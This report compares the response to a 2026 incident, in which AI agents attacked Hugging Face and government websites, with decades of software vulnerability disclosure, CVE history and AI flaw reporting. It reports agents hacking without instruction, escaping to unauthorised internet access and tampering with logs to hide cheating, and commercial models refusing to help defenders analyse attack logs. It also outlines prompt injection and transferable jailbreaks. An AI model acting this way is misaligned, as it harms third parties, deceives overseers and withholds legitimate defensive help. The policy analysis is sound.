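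A second report followed a week later. On 17 June, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, apparently to answer a benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying. One request contained a crude attempt to make the site's database ignore its filters. The researchers told the department 100 days later, on 25 September, and the department said it had seen no impact on its services. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also reports attack attempts in 13 of 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada, from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The researchers could not confidently attribute those attempts to OpenAI.

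Other developers' agents have behaved similarly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in October that its agents had tried to break into government websites during testing (Moon 2026, *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*). Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list of cases, includes attempts by Chinese models and xAI's Grok 4.5 to get past the US Environmental Protection Agency's registration and anti-bot checks. In another entry, from 14 October, both the model and its operator are unknown.

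Jack Cable of Corridor called the hacks "quite limited, quite rudimentary" in Sabin (2026), *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*, and pointed out that defenders have known for decades how to prevent most of them. He was more worried that agents with mundane tasks had tried hacking at all. The failed attempts also matter for incident response because they left traces in public for months, and for most of that time nobody whose job it was to act on the traces knew about them.

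### The source and the target

On 16 October 2026 the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), acting through its Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents of this kind. The most useful part of *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* may be its definition of a control incident, which the agencies call an "SI control incident" (SI stands for super intelligence). It is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. A near-miss is an event that had a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident but did not become one.

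A control incident is one caused by an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident is one that targets a computer system or the information on it, so one event can be both. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. Hugging Face had to close its vulnerabilities and replace its credentials, while OpenAI had to stop the agents, work out why they had acted as they did and find everyone else they had affected. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* acknowledges that the company at first treated the attack mainly as a security issue, and only later as a problem with how its models pursue hard tasks.

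A control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' other examples include an agent making unauthorised payments and one operating physical machinery in ways nobody permitted. By their definition, OpenAI had a control incident on 26 May at the latest, when its agents gained internet access they were not supposed to have.

The agencies do not treat prompt injection as primarily a control incident, because they count whatever an agent does in response to an attacker's hidden text as instructed. This makes sense, since there is an attacker to find and an entry point to close. But a victim usually can't tell whether an attacker directed the agent or it acted unprompted, because the requests that reach a website look the same either way. The records that would settle the question belong to the developer or the operator. Cable and colleagues had this problem with the Department of Education,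 where they could not explain some of the queries without seeing the agents' reasoning.

The definition also has a gap when an agent follows a message from another agent. The message works somewhat like an instruction, but the sender is neither the agent's operator nor clearly an adversary. OpenAI lists such messages among the causes of the July attack because they led other agents to abandon their tasks.

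### Who is there to call

Some institutions for AI incidents predate the attack. In 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the original CERT, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) to deal with threats, vulnerabilities and incidents involving AI systems. AISIRT is the closest thing to a direct successor to CERT and, like CERT, it can coordinate and advise but cannot give orders.

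The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, modeled on the ISACs in finance and other industries, which is still only planned. It also called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine for the public and private sectors. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop, includes that passage.

More than 400 people attended that workshop on 14 May 2026, the day after OpenAI's agents began to discover one another's messages. NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's summary of the report, lists the work still to do. NIST needs to update its main guide to incident response and consider new resources for model developers. Work also remains on monitoring,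 collecting evidence, sharing information, and dividing responsibility among developers, deployers and users. That division of responsibility is a basic matter, and the list shows that the government was still at an early stage.

The October practices fill in part of the list. They run from preparation through detection, response and recovery to reporting, and their main audience is organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. Some of the advice on preparation reads like a reply to OpenAI's summer:

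- Developers should give an agent access only to what its task requires, and restrict communication between agents to intended channels.
- They should build ways to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly.
- They should agree in advance on what counts as a control incident or a near-miss and how severe it is, and run drills.
- They should open a channel through which affected outsiders can report incidents to them.

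The three reporting practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies still list a common severity scale as future work, so two developers can grade the same event differently. In December CISA added guidance on containing intrusions by agents.

The October practices appeared 87 days after OpenAI's disclosure, compared with 34 days for CERT's first call, and they are a document rather than a team that victims can call. The comparison is a little unfair, because CISA, AISIRT and hundreds of other response teams already existed in 2026. A victim of an agent can call the same teams as any other hacking victim, but can't easily learn from them who developed the agent.

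### Duties to report

Slides from the May workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuous exchange that helps developers, researchers and governments learn from one another. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about an event that meets some threshold. Both are voluntary under the October practices, but a few laws require the developers of the most capable models to report incidents.

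| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
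| EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The thresholds matter more than the deadlines. California's law covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the fourth could apply. OpenAI found that models had sometimes tampered with their logs to hide their cheating. This happened during a test of hacking, not deception, so a lawyer could probably argue either way about whether the fourth kind applies.

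The European rules have a similar gap. A serious incident under the AI Act means death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. The act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the reporting rules may therefore not cover the internal model that carried out most of the breach. The Commission may soon test this. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that it plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

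These laws require the company whose model caused the harm to report it, whereas CIRCIA, the American rule on critical infrastructure, will require victims to report because attackers won't report themselves. In this respect, agents are easier to deal with than the hackers CERT faced. A developer can be identified and contacted, has lawyers and a reputation to protect, and can search its own records to find and warn victims who never noticed anything.

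However, a developer can report only what it has noticed, and each deadline runs from when the developer discovers or establishes the incident. OpenAI would have comfortably met a 72-hour deadline for Hugging Face if the count started on 20 July, but it would have missed every deadline in the table if the count started on 26 May.

Critics of the October practices usually complain that nothing happens to a developer who ignores them. The agencies respond that the field is moving fast and that new technical solutions will keep changing the details. That is a reasonable argument against writing the technical controls into law, but a much weaker one against a duty to notify, which depends very little on technology. CERT's history also supports the critics on notification, since voluntary reporting left the government unaware of many attacks.

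### Evidence and authority

In 1988, any site with an infected computer had a copy of the worm to take apart. Victims of an AI agent see its requests and commands, but the model, its instructions and the record of its reasoning stay with whoever ran it. Outside investigators therefore depend on the developer's cooperation. METR and Redwood got access to the July attack, but OpenAI chose the dates. Transluce and Corridor had no such access, so they used a scanning service and a Portuguese web archive, which had recorded the agents' requests by accident.

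Even the developer can struggle with the volume of records. TechSpot reports that OpenAI is using about 7,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips for its review, at more than $500,000 a day, with AI systems filtering the records before people look at them. A smaller company, or one running somebody else's model, could not afford a search on this scale. Collecting and keeping evidence would be the easiest of the ten practices to turn into a legal requirement.

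The first gap in authority was inside OpenAI, where the on-call staff who looked at the June alert decided that the test could continue, and no rule required them to escalate the decision. OpenAI has since promised a protocol that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause a system, isolate it or approve its return. Outside the company, no American response team could have ordered a halt. The European Commission has had the power to restrict a model's access to the EU market since August 2026, but that would do little about a model that its developer never meant to sell.

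In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He also asked how the case differed from the Morris worm, which was another experiment that escaped. A jury convicted Morris, who was a graduate student when he released the worm, under that act in 1990. The difference is probably intent. Morris meant to enter other people's computers, even if he did not mean to damage them, whereas there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents inside Hugging Face. One of Schneier's readers answered that the case looked more like recklessness, which the act was poorly suited to. If that reader is right, criminal law gives developers of agents less reason to be careful than it gave Morris.

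The White House's AI task force does not include CISA, the federal agency with the most practice in coordinating responses across companies. Critics count this as another gap in authority. CISA co-wrote the October practices with NIST and the NSA, but that does not give it a seat where the White House decides who leads in an emergency.

### Help for the victims

Hugging Face had good engineers and its own computing power, but commercial AI models still refused to help it investigate the attack, a problem no victim in 1988 could have had. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct what had happened. They first tried leading commercial models, whose safety filters blocked the work because the material was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on their own machines and did in hours what would normally take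 days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before they need one. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. A response team could arrange such access for its members before an attack.

On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing power for building defences and to release the details of the incident so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published many of the details a month later. The request for computing power was a private negotiation between the two companies, and Hugging Face had a strong position because its case was famous.

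Most of the other organisations are not in that position. The October practices are addressed mainly to developers. They tell developers to coordinate with affected parties and accept reports from them, but they give victims no right to see the records of what an agent did, to get an independent account of it or to receive compensation. A university library that receives a notice from OpenAI can still follow the good advice to replace its passwords and patch its software, but it has to ask OpenAI what the agent took.

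## How did reporting software flaws become an accepted practice?

A response team usually starts work after a break-in. The break-in might be prevented if whoever finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker, the maker writes a patch and customers install it. In the late 1980s finders often had nobody suitable to tell, and makers were in no hurry to fix flaws. People argued for about 25 years before they roughly agreed on how long a finder should keep a flaw secret, and the period still varies.

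### Closed lists and vague advisories

At that time system administrators shared vulnerabilities on private mailing lists whose organisers vetted each subscriber. They wanted to inform defenders without informing attackers, which proved difficult. Suelette Dreyfus's *Underground* (1997), a history of Australian hackers, describes how the hackers sought the archive of one such list, Zardoz, because it was a collection of ways to break into other people's computers. People also traded vulnerabilities privately, according to recollections gathered in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, although some public discussion had gone on since about 1984.

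From late 1988, anyone who found a flaw could report it to CERT, which told the vendors, waited for patches and then published an advisory. Many readers found the advisories unhelpful. In *Pro Disclosure*, Corey (1994) agreed with another administrator who complained that CERT listed the vendors with patched versions but did not explain the problem. Many versions of Unix contained the same old Berkeley code, so an administrator whose version was not listed could not tell whether it was safe or whether its vendor had done nothing.

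The internet engineer Paul Vixie defended CERT in the same discussion, arguing that it does a good service if it manages to tell vendors about a bug before everybody knows. Gream (1994) replied that the delay was the problem. In the sequence they were discussing, attackers find a hole and use it widely before a defender notices and tells CERT. CERT then tells the vendors, some of whom write a patch while others ignore the report, and CERT announces the hole. In such a case, secrecy mostly keeps the information from the people who need to defend themselves.

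### Bugtraq and the case for publishing everything

This exchange took place on Bugtraq, an open mailing list that Scott Chasin had started in November 1993. USENIX (1999) describes it as a forum for "no-holds-barred discussion" of vulnerabilities. It became the centre of the movement for full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw's details to everyone at once, whether or not a patch exists.

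Supporters of full disclosure thought that vendors would delay fixing a flaw for as long as their customers didn't know about it. Publication embarrassed the vendor and gave administrators enough detail to protect themselves, for instance by switching off the vulnerable program. One subscriber hoped that bugs would be widely fixed within months of discovery instead of years. Simmons (1994) agreed that this was the list's purpose, but also thought that CERT did a different and useful job.

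Opponents answered that the same details helped attackers, and they had some evidence from Bugtraq. In December 1995 a subscriber posted working code for a buffer overflow, the kind of attack the Morris worm had used against fingerd seven years earlier. Huger (1999), in *Historical Bugtraq Question*, suggested that this post made the buffer overflow a common technique, and asked other subscribers for evidence to the contrary. Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, complained in July 2000 that full disclosure was "creating armies and armies of script kiddies", people who run attack tools they could not have written. But ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* also quotes Elias Levy, who ran Bugtraq by then and thought that full disclosure had gone from an extreme position to the accepted one in ten years.

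Publishing on Bugtraq also helped hackers' careers. Synack's *From subversives to CEOs* describes how finding and documenting vulnerabilities gave some hackers a route to legitimacy and well-paid work. This self-interest probably helped keep the reports coming.

### From arguments to deadlines

In June 2000 a researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy published RFPolicy, a compromise policy that finders could send to a vendor along with their report. The vendor had five working days to reply. If it replied and kept the finder informed, the two could negotiate a publication date. If it didn't reply, the finder was free to publish.

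CERT/CC adopted its own deadline that October. It would publish every vulnerability 45 days after it was reported, even if the vendor had no patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It could publish earlier if attackers were already using the vulnerability, or later if the fix required changing an established standard. The policy also meant that CERT/CC would publish more, since it had previously issued advisories only about especially serious problems, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*. It still refused to publish exploits, Government Technology reported.

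CERT/CC announced its 45-day disclosure policy on Bugtraq six days before it took effect (Hernan, 2000, *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*). The press saw the policy as a threat to vendors, and Luening (2000), in *Security group issues ultimatum for bug patches*, reported that it could lead to greater openness. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period, though vendors can negotiate.

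A series of damaging worms spread in 2001, and Microsoft blamed full disclosure. In an essay that October, *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre argued that researchers had given the worms' creators their methods by publishing exploits. He wanted researchers to keep looking for vulnerabilities but leave out the instructions for exploiting them, which he thought administrators didn't need in order to install a patch. Bruce Schneier answered in his newsletter that vendors had ignored private reports for years and would do so again if nobody could publish.

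Culp's examples supported his case less than they seemed to. Code Red, the best known of these worms, appeared about a month after Microsoft released a patch for the vulnerability it exploited. Publication of the flaw may have helped the worm's author, but the worm spread because so many customers had not installed the patch.

In February 2002 Steve Christey of Mitre and Chris Wysopal of the security company @stake tried to turn the emerging customs into an internet standard. Their draft gave vendors seven days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to try to fix the problem. They withdrew it within weeks, after members of the Internet Engineering Task Force objected that a technical standards body should not regulate how people behave. A group of security companies and software makers, including Microsoft, published its own guidelines in 2003.

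Google set the next important deadline in 2014, when it created Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities in its own and other companies' products. Every vendor had 90 days to fix a vulnerability before Google published it, a deadline Google could enforce by itself. In January 2015 it published a Windows vulnerability two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk for the sake of a principle. Google kept the deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors about to release a patch.

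By Project Zero's own figures, vendors took an average of about 80 days to fix the vulnerabilities it reported in 2018 and 52 days in 2021. Its disclosure deadline is a plausible reason for the drop, but most of these vendors were large and were also improving their processes at the time.

The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, also from 2014, covers how a vendor should receive reports and publish advisories, but it sets no universal deadline. By 2014 most large vendors accepted coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. A vendor that ignores a report knows that full disclosure is still possible.

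### What publication did to patches and attacks

Both sides in the dispute made claims that researchers could test. Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and Yubao Yang tested the claims about vendors in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq, to measure how long each vendor took to produce a patch, and compared vulnerabilities that were still secret with ones already public. Once a vulnerability became public, the chance that its vendor would release a patch at any given moment rose nearly two and a half times.

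This is good evidence for publication, with some limits. The published vulnerabilities were not chosen at random, so the comparison depends on statistical controls for factors such as severity. It also measures only how soon a patch appeared, not how good the patch was or whether customers installed it.

The opponents' claim was also partly right. In 2006 Arora and Telang, with Anand Nandkumar, studied attacks on honeypots, which are computers that researchers leave exposed in order to watch intruders. A patch for a previously secret vulnerability set off a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the old program with the new one to see what the vendor changed, so a vendor can't avoid the problem by releasing a patch without saying what it fixes.

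*Windows of Vulnerability* (2000), by William Arbaugh, William Fithen and John McHugh, traced when most of the harm happened. They took three vulnerabilities, in a sample program for web servers, a mail server and the software that looks up internet names, and plotted the break-ins reported to CERT/CC against each one's history. Most intrusions came after a patch was available, and they became widespread when somebody automated the exploit. In a follow-up in 2001, the three men and Hilary Browne found that the growth in reported incidents fitted a simple formula:

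C = I + S × √M

Here C is the total number of incidents so far, M is the time since exploitation began, and I and S are constants fitted to each vulnerability. Because of the square root, incidents come quickly at first and then more slowly, but they don't stop.

Three cases are a small sample, and the researchers needed ones with many reported break-ins, so the typical vulnerability may attract far less attention. But the result fits what GAO found after the 1988 worm. It suggests that debating whether to publish on day 30 or day 90 leaves out a large part of the problem, because many machines stay unpatched much longer.

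Eric Rescorla asked whether anyone should be looking for vulnerabilities at all. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004) he compared two outcomes. If a well-meaning researcher finds and publishes a vulnerability, attacks on unpatched machines cost some amount W. If the researcher never finds it, criminals may discover it with probability p and exploit it in secret, at a cost of B. Finding and publishing reduces the expected harm only if:

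p × B > W

If p is one in ten, secret exploitation has to do more than ten times as much damage as the attacks that follow publication for finding the flaw to be worthwhile. Finding vulnerabilities could still be worthwhile over time if it depleted the supply of them. Rescorla tested this with data from ICAT, the forerunner of today's US vulnerability database, and found little evidence that programs were running out of vulnerabilities as they aged.

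Later evidence is mixed. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied seven and a half years of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take unusual care over security. Reports of vulnerabilities in its oldest code became less frequent, although half of those vulnerabilities had survived for at least 2.6 years. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 secret exploits and estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7 per cent of the underlying vulnerabilities each year. A rate that low supports Rescorla's argument, but the rate may well be higher now that many people search the same code with similar AI tools.

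Rescorla's calculation also leaves out the effect on vendors. A company that expects outsiders to examine its product and publish the flaws they find has a reason to write the next version more carefully. Much of the case for disclosure depends on this effect, but nobody has measured it convincingly.

### One report, from private notice to installed patch

The Heartbleed vulnerability of 2014 illustrates each stage. It was in OpenSSL, a free program that a large share of websites used to encrypt their traffic. To check that an encrypted connection still works, one computer can send the other a short message and a number stating its length, and the other sends the message back. OpenSSL did not check that the number matched the message's actual length. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, possibly including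 passwords or the site's private key.

Neel Mehta of Google found the mistake in March. Google told the OpenSSL developers on 1 April, and an embargo began while they prepared a patch. A few companies, including the network providers Cloudflare and Akamai, learned of the problem early and protected their own systems. Others, such as Yahoo, found out with everyone else. Choosing whom to tell early cannot be entirely fair, since each additional recipient is another possible leak.

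Then engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, independently found the same vulnerability. They told Finland's national response team, which contacted OpenSSL. Two discoveries so close together made it more likely that somebody else knew too, and the developers immediately published the patch and an advisory, on 7 April. The two reports had received separate CVE numbers, and the list's maintainers later marked one as a duplicate. The vulnerability had gone unnoticed in public code for two years before two teams found it within weeks of each other, which counts against the assumption that rediscovery is rare.

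Users still had to install the patch. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet and estimated in *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014) that between 24 and 55 per cent of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable at first. They saw the first attacks within 22 hours of the announcement. Among the million most popular sites, 11 per cent of those using encryption were still vulnerable two days after the announcement, and about 3 per cent were still vulnerable after nearly two months. The patch also could not protect a key that an attacker had already copied. Only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites replaced their certificates in the following month, and 14 per cent of those kept the old private key, so a stolen copy would still work.

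The researchers then sent emails in two batches to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. Operators in the first batch patched at a rate 47 per cent higher than those not yet emailed. So at least some of the remaining delay occurred because operators didn't know their servers were vulnerable.

### A number for each vulnerability

Before 1999, each security product used its own names for vulnerabilities, so an administrator running two scanners could not easily tell whether both had found the same flaw. David Mann and Steve Christey of Mitre proposed a common list in January 1999, and it opened that September as CVE, with 321 entries. Each vulnerability gets an identifier with a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2017-0144. Vendors, response teams and other approved organisations can assign identifiers themselves, which lets the system handle far more reports than Mitre could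 alone.

An identifier lets a finder, a vendor, a response team and a customer's scanning software refer to the same flaw without settling how serious it is or who should fix it. That is probably why all of them adopted it, including people who disagreed about disclosure.

### Legal protection

For years, researchers who reported a vulnerability risked a lawsuit. In 2002 Hewlett-Packard threatened legal action under US copyright law against the research group SnoSoft, after a member published an exploit for an HP operating system. HP later backed down. In 2005 Cisco sued Michael Lynn over a conference talk about weaknesses in its routers. These cases could discourage researchers who were trying to be responsible more than anonymous attackers, who had much less to fear from a company's lawyers.

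Security researchers gained legal protection piecemeal. In 2015 US copyright officials approved an exemption for good-faith security research, and in 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for such research. Many companies now publish policies that promise not to sue researchers who follow their rules. These protections are useful but incomplete, because the Justice Department's instruction doesn't bind state prosecutors and a company's promise covers only its own systems.

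Governments now encourage reporting. In 2020 CISA ordered US civilian agencies to publish a policy for accepting vulnerability reports. In July 2026 CISA, the NSA and partners in Japan, Britain and the Netherlands issued guidance on setting up disclosure programmes (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*).

### Paying for reports

Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its web browser in 1995, but bug bounties became common only after Google extended them to its websites in 2010. Microsoft followed in 2013, and companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd now run bounty programmes for other organisations.

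Bounties are good value for the companies that pay them. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner, found that over three years Google had paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on its Chrome browser, and Mozilla about $570,000 for 190 reports on Firefox. The programmes uncovered roughly a quarter of the vulnerabilities listed in each browser's advisories, and their cost compared well with that of hiring full-time researchers.

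Bug bounties are cheap partly because the company pays only for results. Ryan Ellis and Yuan Stevens criticise this in *Bounty Everything* (2022), a study of the researchers who look for the flaws. A researcher may search for weeks and earn nothing, either because they found no flaw or because someone else reported it an hour earlier. The company decides whether a report counts and how much it is worth. Many programmes also require confidentiality. Researchers who accept those terms can no longer threaten to publish, which was the main reason vendors listened to them in the 1990s. Bounties have made reporting safer and more respectable, but a company can use them to buy silence about problems it doesn't intend to fix.

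### The backlog at the National Vulnerability Database

By the 2020s much of this system depended on two American programmes. Mitre runs CVE under a contract with CISA. NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which copies each new CVE record within about an hour. NIST then adds details such as a severity score and a machine-readable list of affected products, a step it calls enrichment. Scanning software needs the product list to work out which of a company's machines have a given vulnerability.

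In February 2024 enrichment almost stopped. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) traces this to a contracting failure. NIST relied on a single contractor, under an arrangement reserved for small businesses. A larger company had bought the contractor in 2021, and NIST's managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a replacement, but didn't have one until May 2024. CISA, which had supplied about half of the database's funding in 2023, also stopped paying.

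NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. The inspectors calculated that this required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, CISA started its own enrichment programme, and the two agencies duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work while using the same contractor.

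The inspectors also tested the severity scores that NIST spent so much time on. Pairs of specialists independently scored 69 vulnerabilities and agreed on the full assessment for only 8. This suggests that NIST could drop much of the scoring with little loss, since most reports already arrive with a score. The product lists are harder to give up because CISA stopped making them in December 2024, which left NIST as the only government source.

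### The CVE funding scare

On 15 April 2025 Mitre warned members of the CVE Board, which oversees the programme, that government funding for the programme would run out the next day. Mitre said a break in service would damage vulnerability databases, security tools, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure", MeriTalk reported. CISA extended the contract that night. The $57.8 million contract already included an option to continue until March 2026, according to The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE*, but CISA waited until the last day to use it.

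CISA's Matt Hartman later called this a "contract administration issue" and denied any shortage of money, but Mitre had thanked CISA for finding additional funding. Even by CISA's account, late paperwork at one agency nearly interrupted a service that much of the world uses.

Some board members had already spent a year planning to move the programme to a non-profit, and they launched the CVE Foundation the same week, Government Technology reported. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. These alternatives provide protection if the American programme fails, but too many of them could again leave one vulnerability with several names, the problem that CVE solved.

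### Where both stand in late 2026

CVE's funding now looks more secure. On 21 January 2026 the board heard that funding would not run out in March and that planning extended well beyond that month. A planned amendment to the annual defence bill would write CISA's role in the programme into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials have warned Congress that detailed rules could make the programme slow to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

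The number of reports is now the bigger problem. In May the inspectors expected more than 60,000 new CVEs in 2026. By September there were already 67,000, with a forecast of 96,000 for the year, and *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) attributes the surge to AI-assisted research. The year's total passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). Much of this growth comes from people looking harder for flaws, so it doesn't show that software has become less safe, but somebody still has to process the records.

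CISA published a plan in September to improve the quality of CVE records. Brian Fox of the software company Sonatype welcomed the aim but wanted to see better data before believing in the plan. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, objected that it would not help with the large and growing share of records that lack a machine-readable product name (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

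NIST no longer tries to analyse every reported software vulnerability. It analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since 15 April 2026 it has given priority to vulnerabilities that attackers are known to be using and to those in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical, according to Security Boulevard's *NIST to Stop Rating Non-Priority Flaws Due to Volume Increase* (2026). It moved the backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled", so most of those vulnerabilities may never be analysed.

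NIST is also building an AI agent to help with enrichment (NIST, 2026, *ITL AI Webinar*). In August it asked the public 30 questions about how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database, with answers due by 13 October (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). For now, anyone who needs details of a lower-priority vulnerability can email NIST, which will schedule the work "as resources allow" (NIST, 2026).

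## Does flaw reporting work for AI agents?

By 2014 most large software vendors had accepted coordinated disclosure, but AI now strains it. People who find flaws in AI agents often have no good place to report them, and people who use AI to search ordinary software are finding vulnerabilities faster than maintainers can fix them.

"Flaw" is a wider term than "vulnerability". It means any condition or behaviour that allows a breach of a safety or security policy, with or without an attacker. An agent that forwards private emails because a stranger hid an instruction in one of them has a flaw. So does an agent that deletes a customer's records after misreading a request.

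### Twelve places to send a report

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Some belonged to developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, some to coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, and others to databases of AI incidents. The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations in the summer of 2025. They identified five problems:

- **Finding the right channel.** Many AI researchers did not know that the developers' reporting channels existed, and fewer still knew about CERT/CC. Only 3 of the 12 systems allowed anonymous reports, 9 allowed public disclosure and 8 coordinated with other organisations.
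- **Scope.** Each system accepted different kinds of flaw and sorted them into different categories.
- **Information.** The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Most collected only the model's name, although a developer also needs the version and the product through which the user reached it.
- **Sharing.** The researchers found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw.
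- **Illegal material.** Few systems told people what to do when the evidence, such as a generated image of child abuse, may itself be a crime to possess or send.

The researchers conclude that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" software flaw reporting. It may be worse in one respect than software reporting was in 1989, when someone who found a flaw had an obvious number to call.

### One report from start to finish

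FLARE-AI is also the name of the researchers' remedy, a single open-source form that can send one report to many recipients. Suppose a researcher finds that an email agent leaks private messages after it reads a certain web page. The report would travel as follows:

1. The researcher answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could misuse it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. A yes to the last question brings up directions to the proper authorities, and the form goes no further.
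2. The researcher describes the flaw. Six fields are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. FLARE-AI suggests recipients from a list of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. The researcher chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it to nobody. By default, the system keeps no copy.
4. If the researcher picks CERT/CC, the report goes into VINCE, the platform on which CERT/CC handles software vulnerabilities. Its staff review the report with AISIRT, the AI response team at the same institute.
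5. If the flaw warrants it, CERT/CC looks for other products with the same weakness and contacts their makers. It can issue CVE identifiers and publish a note to warn users.

The last step is the most valuable. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT, points out that a person who spots a problem in one model isn't "looking across all the vendors" for other models that share it. CERT/CC has done this cross-vendor checking since 1988, so FLARE-AI's designers did not have to build a new institution.

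Nobody has yet measured whether the reporting form leads to more reports or quicker repairs. Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes by asking security researchers to file reports on flaws they had already found. This is a good way to find confusing questions, but it reveals little else. Sending details of an unrepaired flaw to more people also makes a leak more likely.

### Why an AI flaw is harder to close

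Heartbleed was a mistake in one program, but a flaw in an AI model may also exist in models from several other companies, each with hundreds of products built on it. No single developer can repair a shared flaw for everyone. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that text designed to defeat the safeguards of freely available models often worked on commercial ones too.

Developers may also have trouble seeing the flaw for themselves. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so an agent can behave well on one run and badly on the next, given the same input. If it misbehaves with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is:

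1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose an attack works 5 per cent of the time. A developer who tries it 20 times has a 36 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time, and might reasonably close the report. But an attacker who tries it on 100 people's agents is more than 99 per cent likely to succeed against at least one of them.

Developers also have no patch that removes a model's tendency to follow injected text. They can train the model to resist it or filter what the agent reads, but both only lower p without bringing it to zero. They can also limit what the agent can do, which may block a particular harm completely but leaves the tendency in place. A CVE record normally lists the vulnerable versions, but no later version would be free of this tendency.

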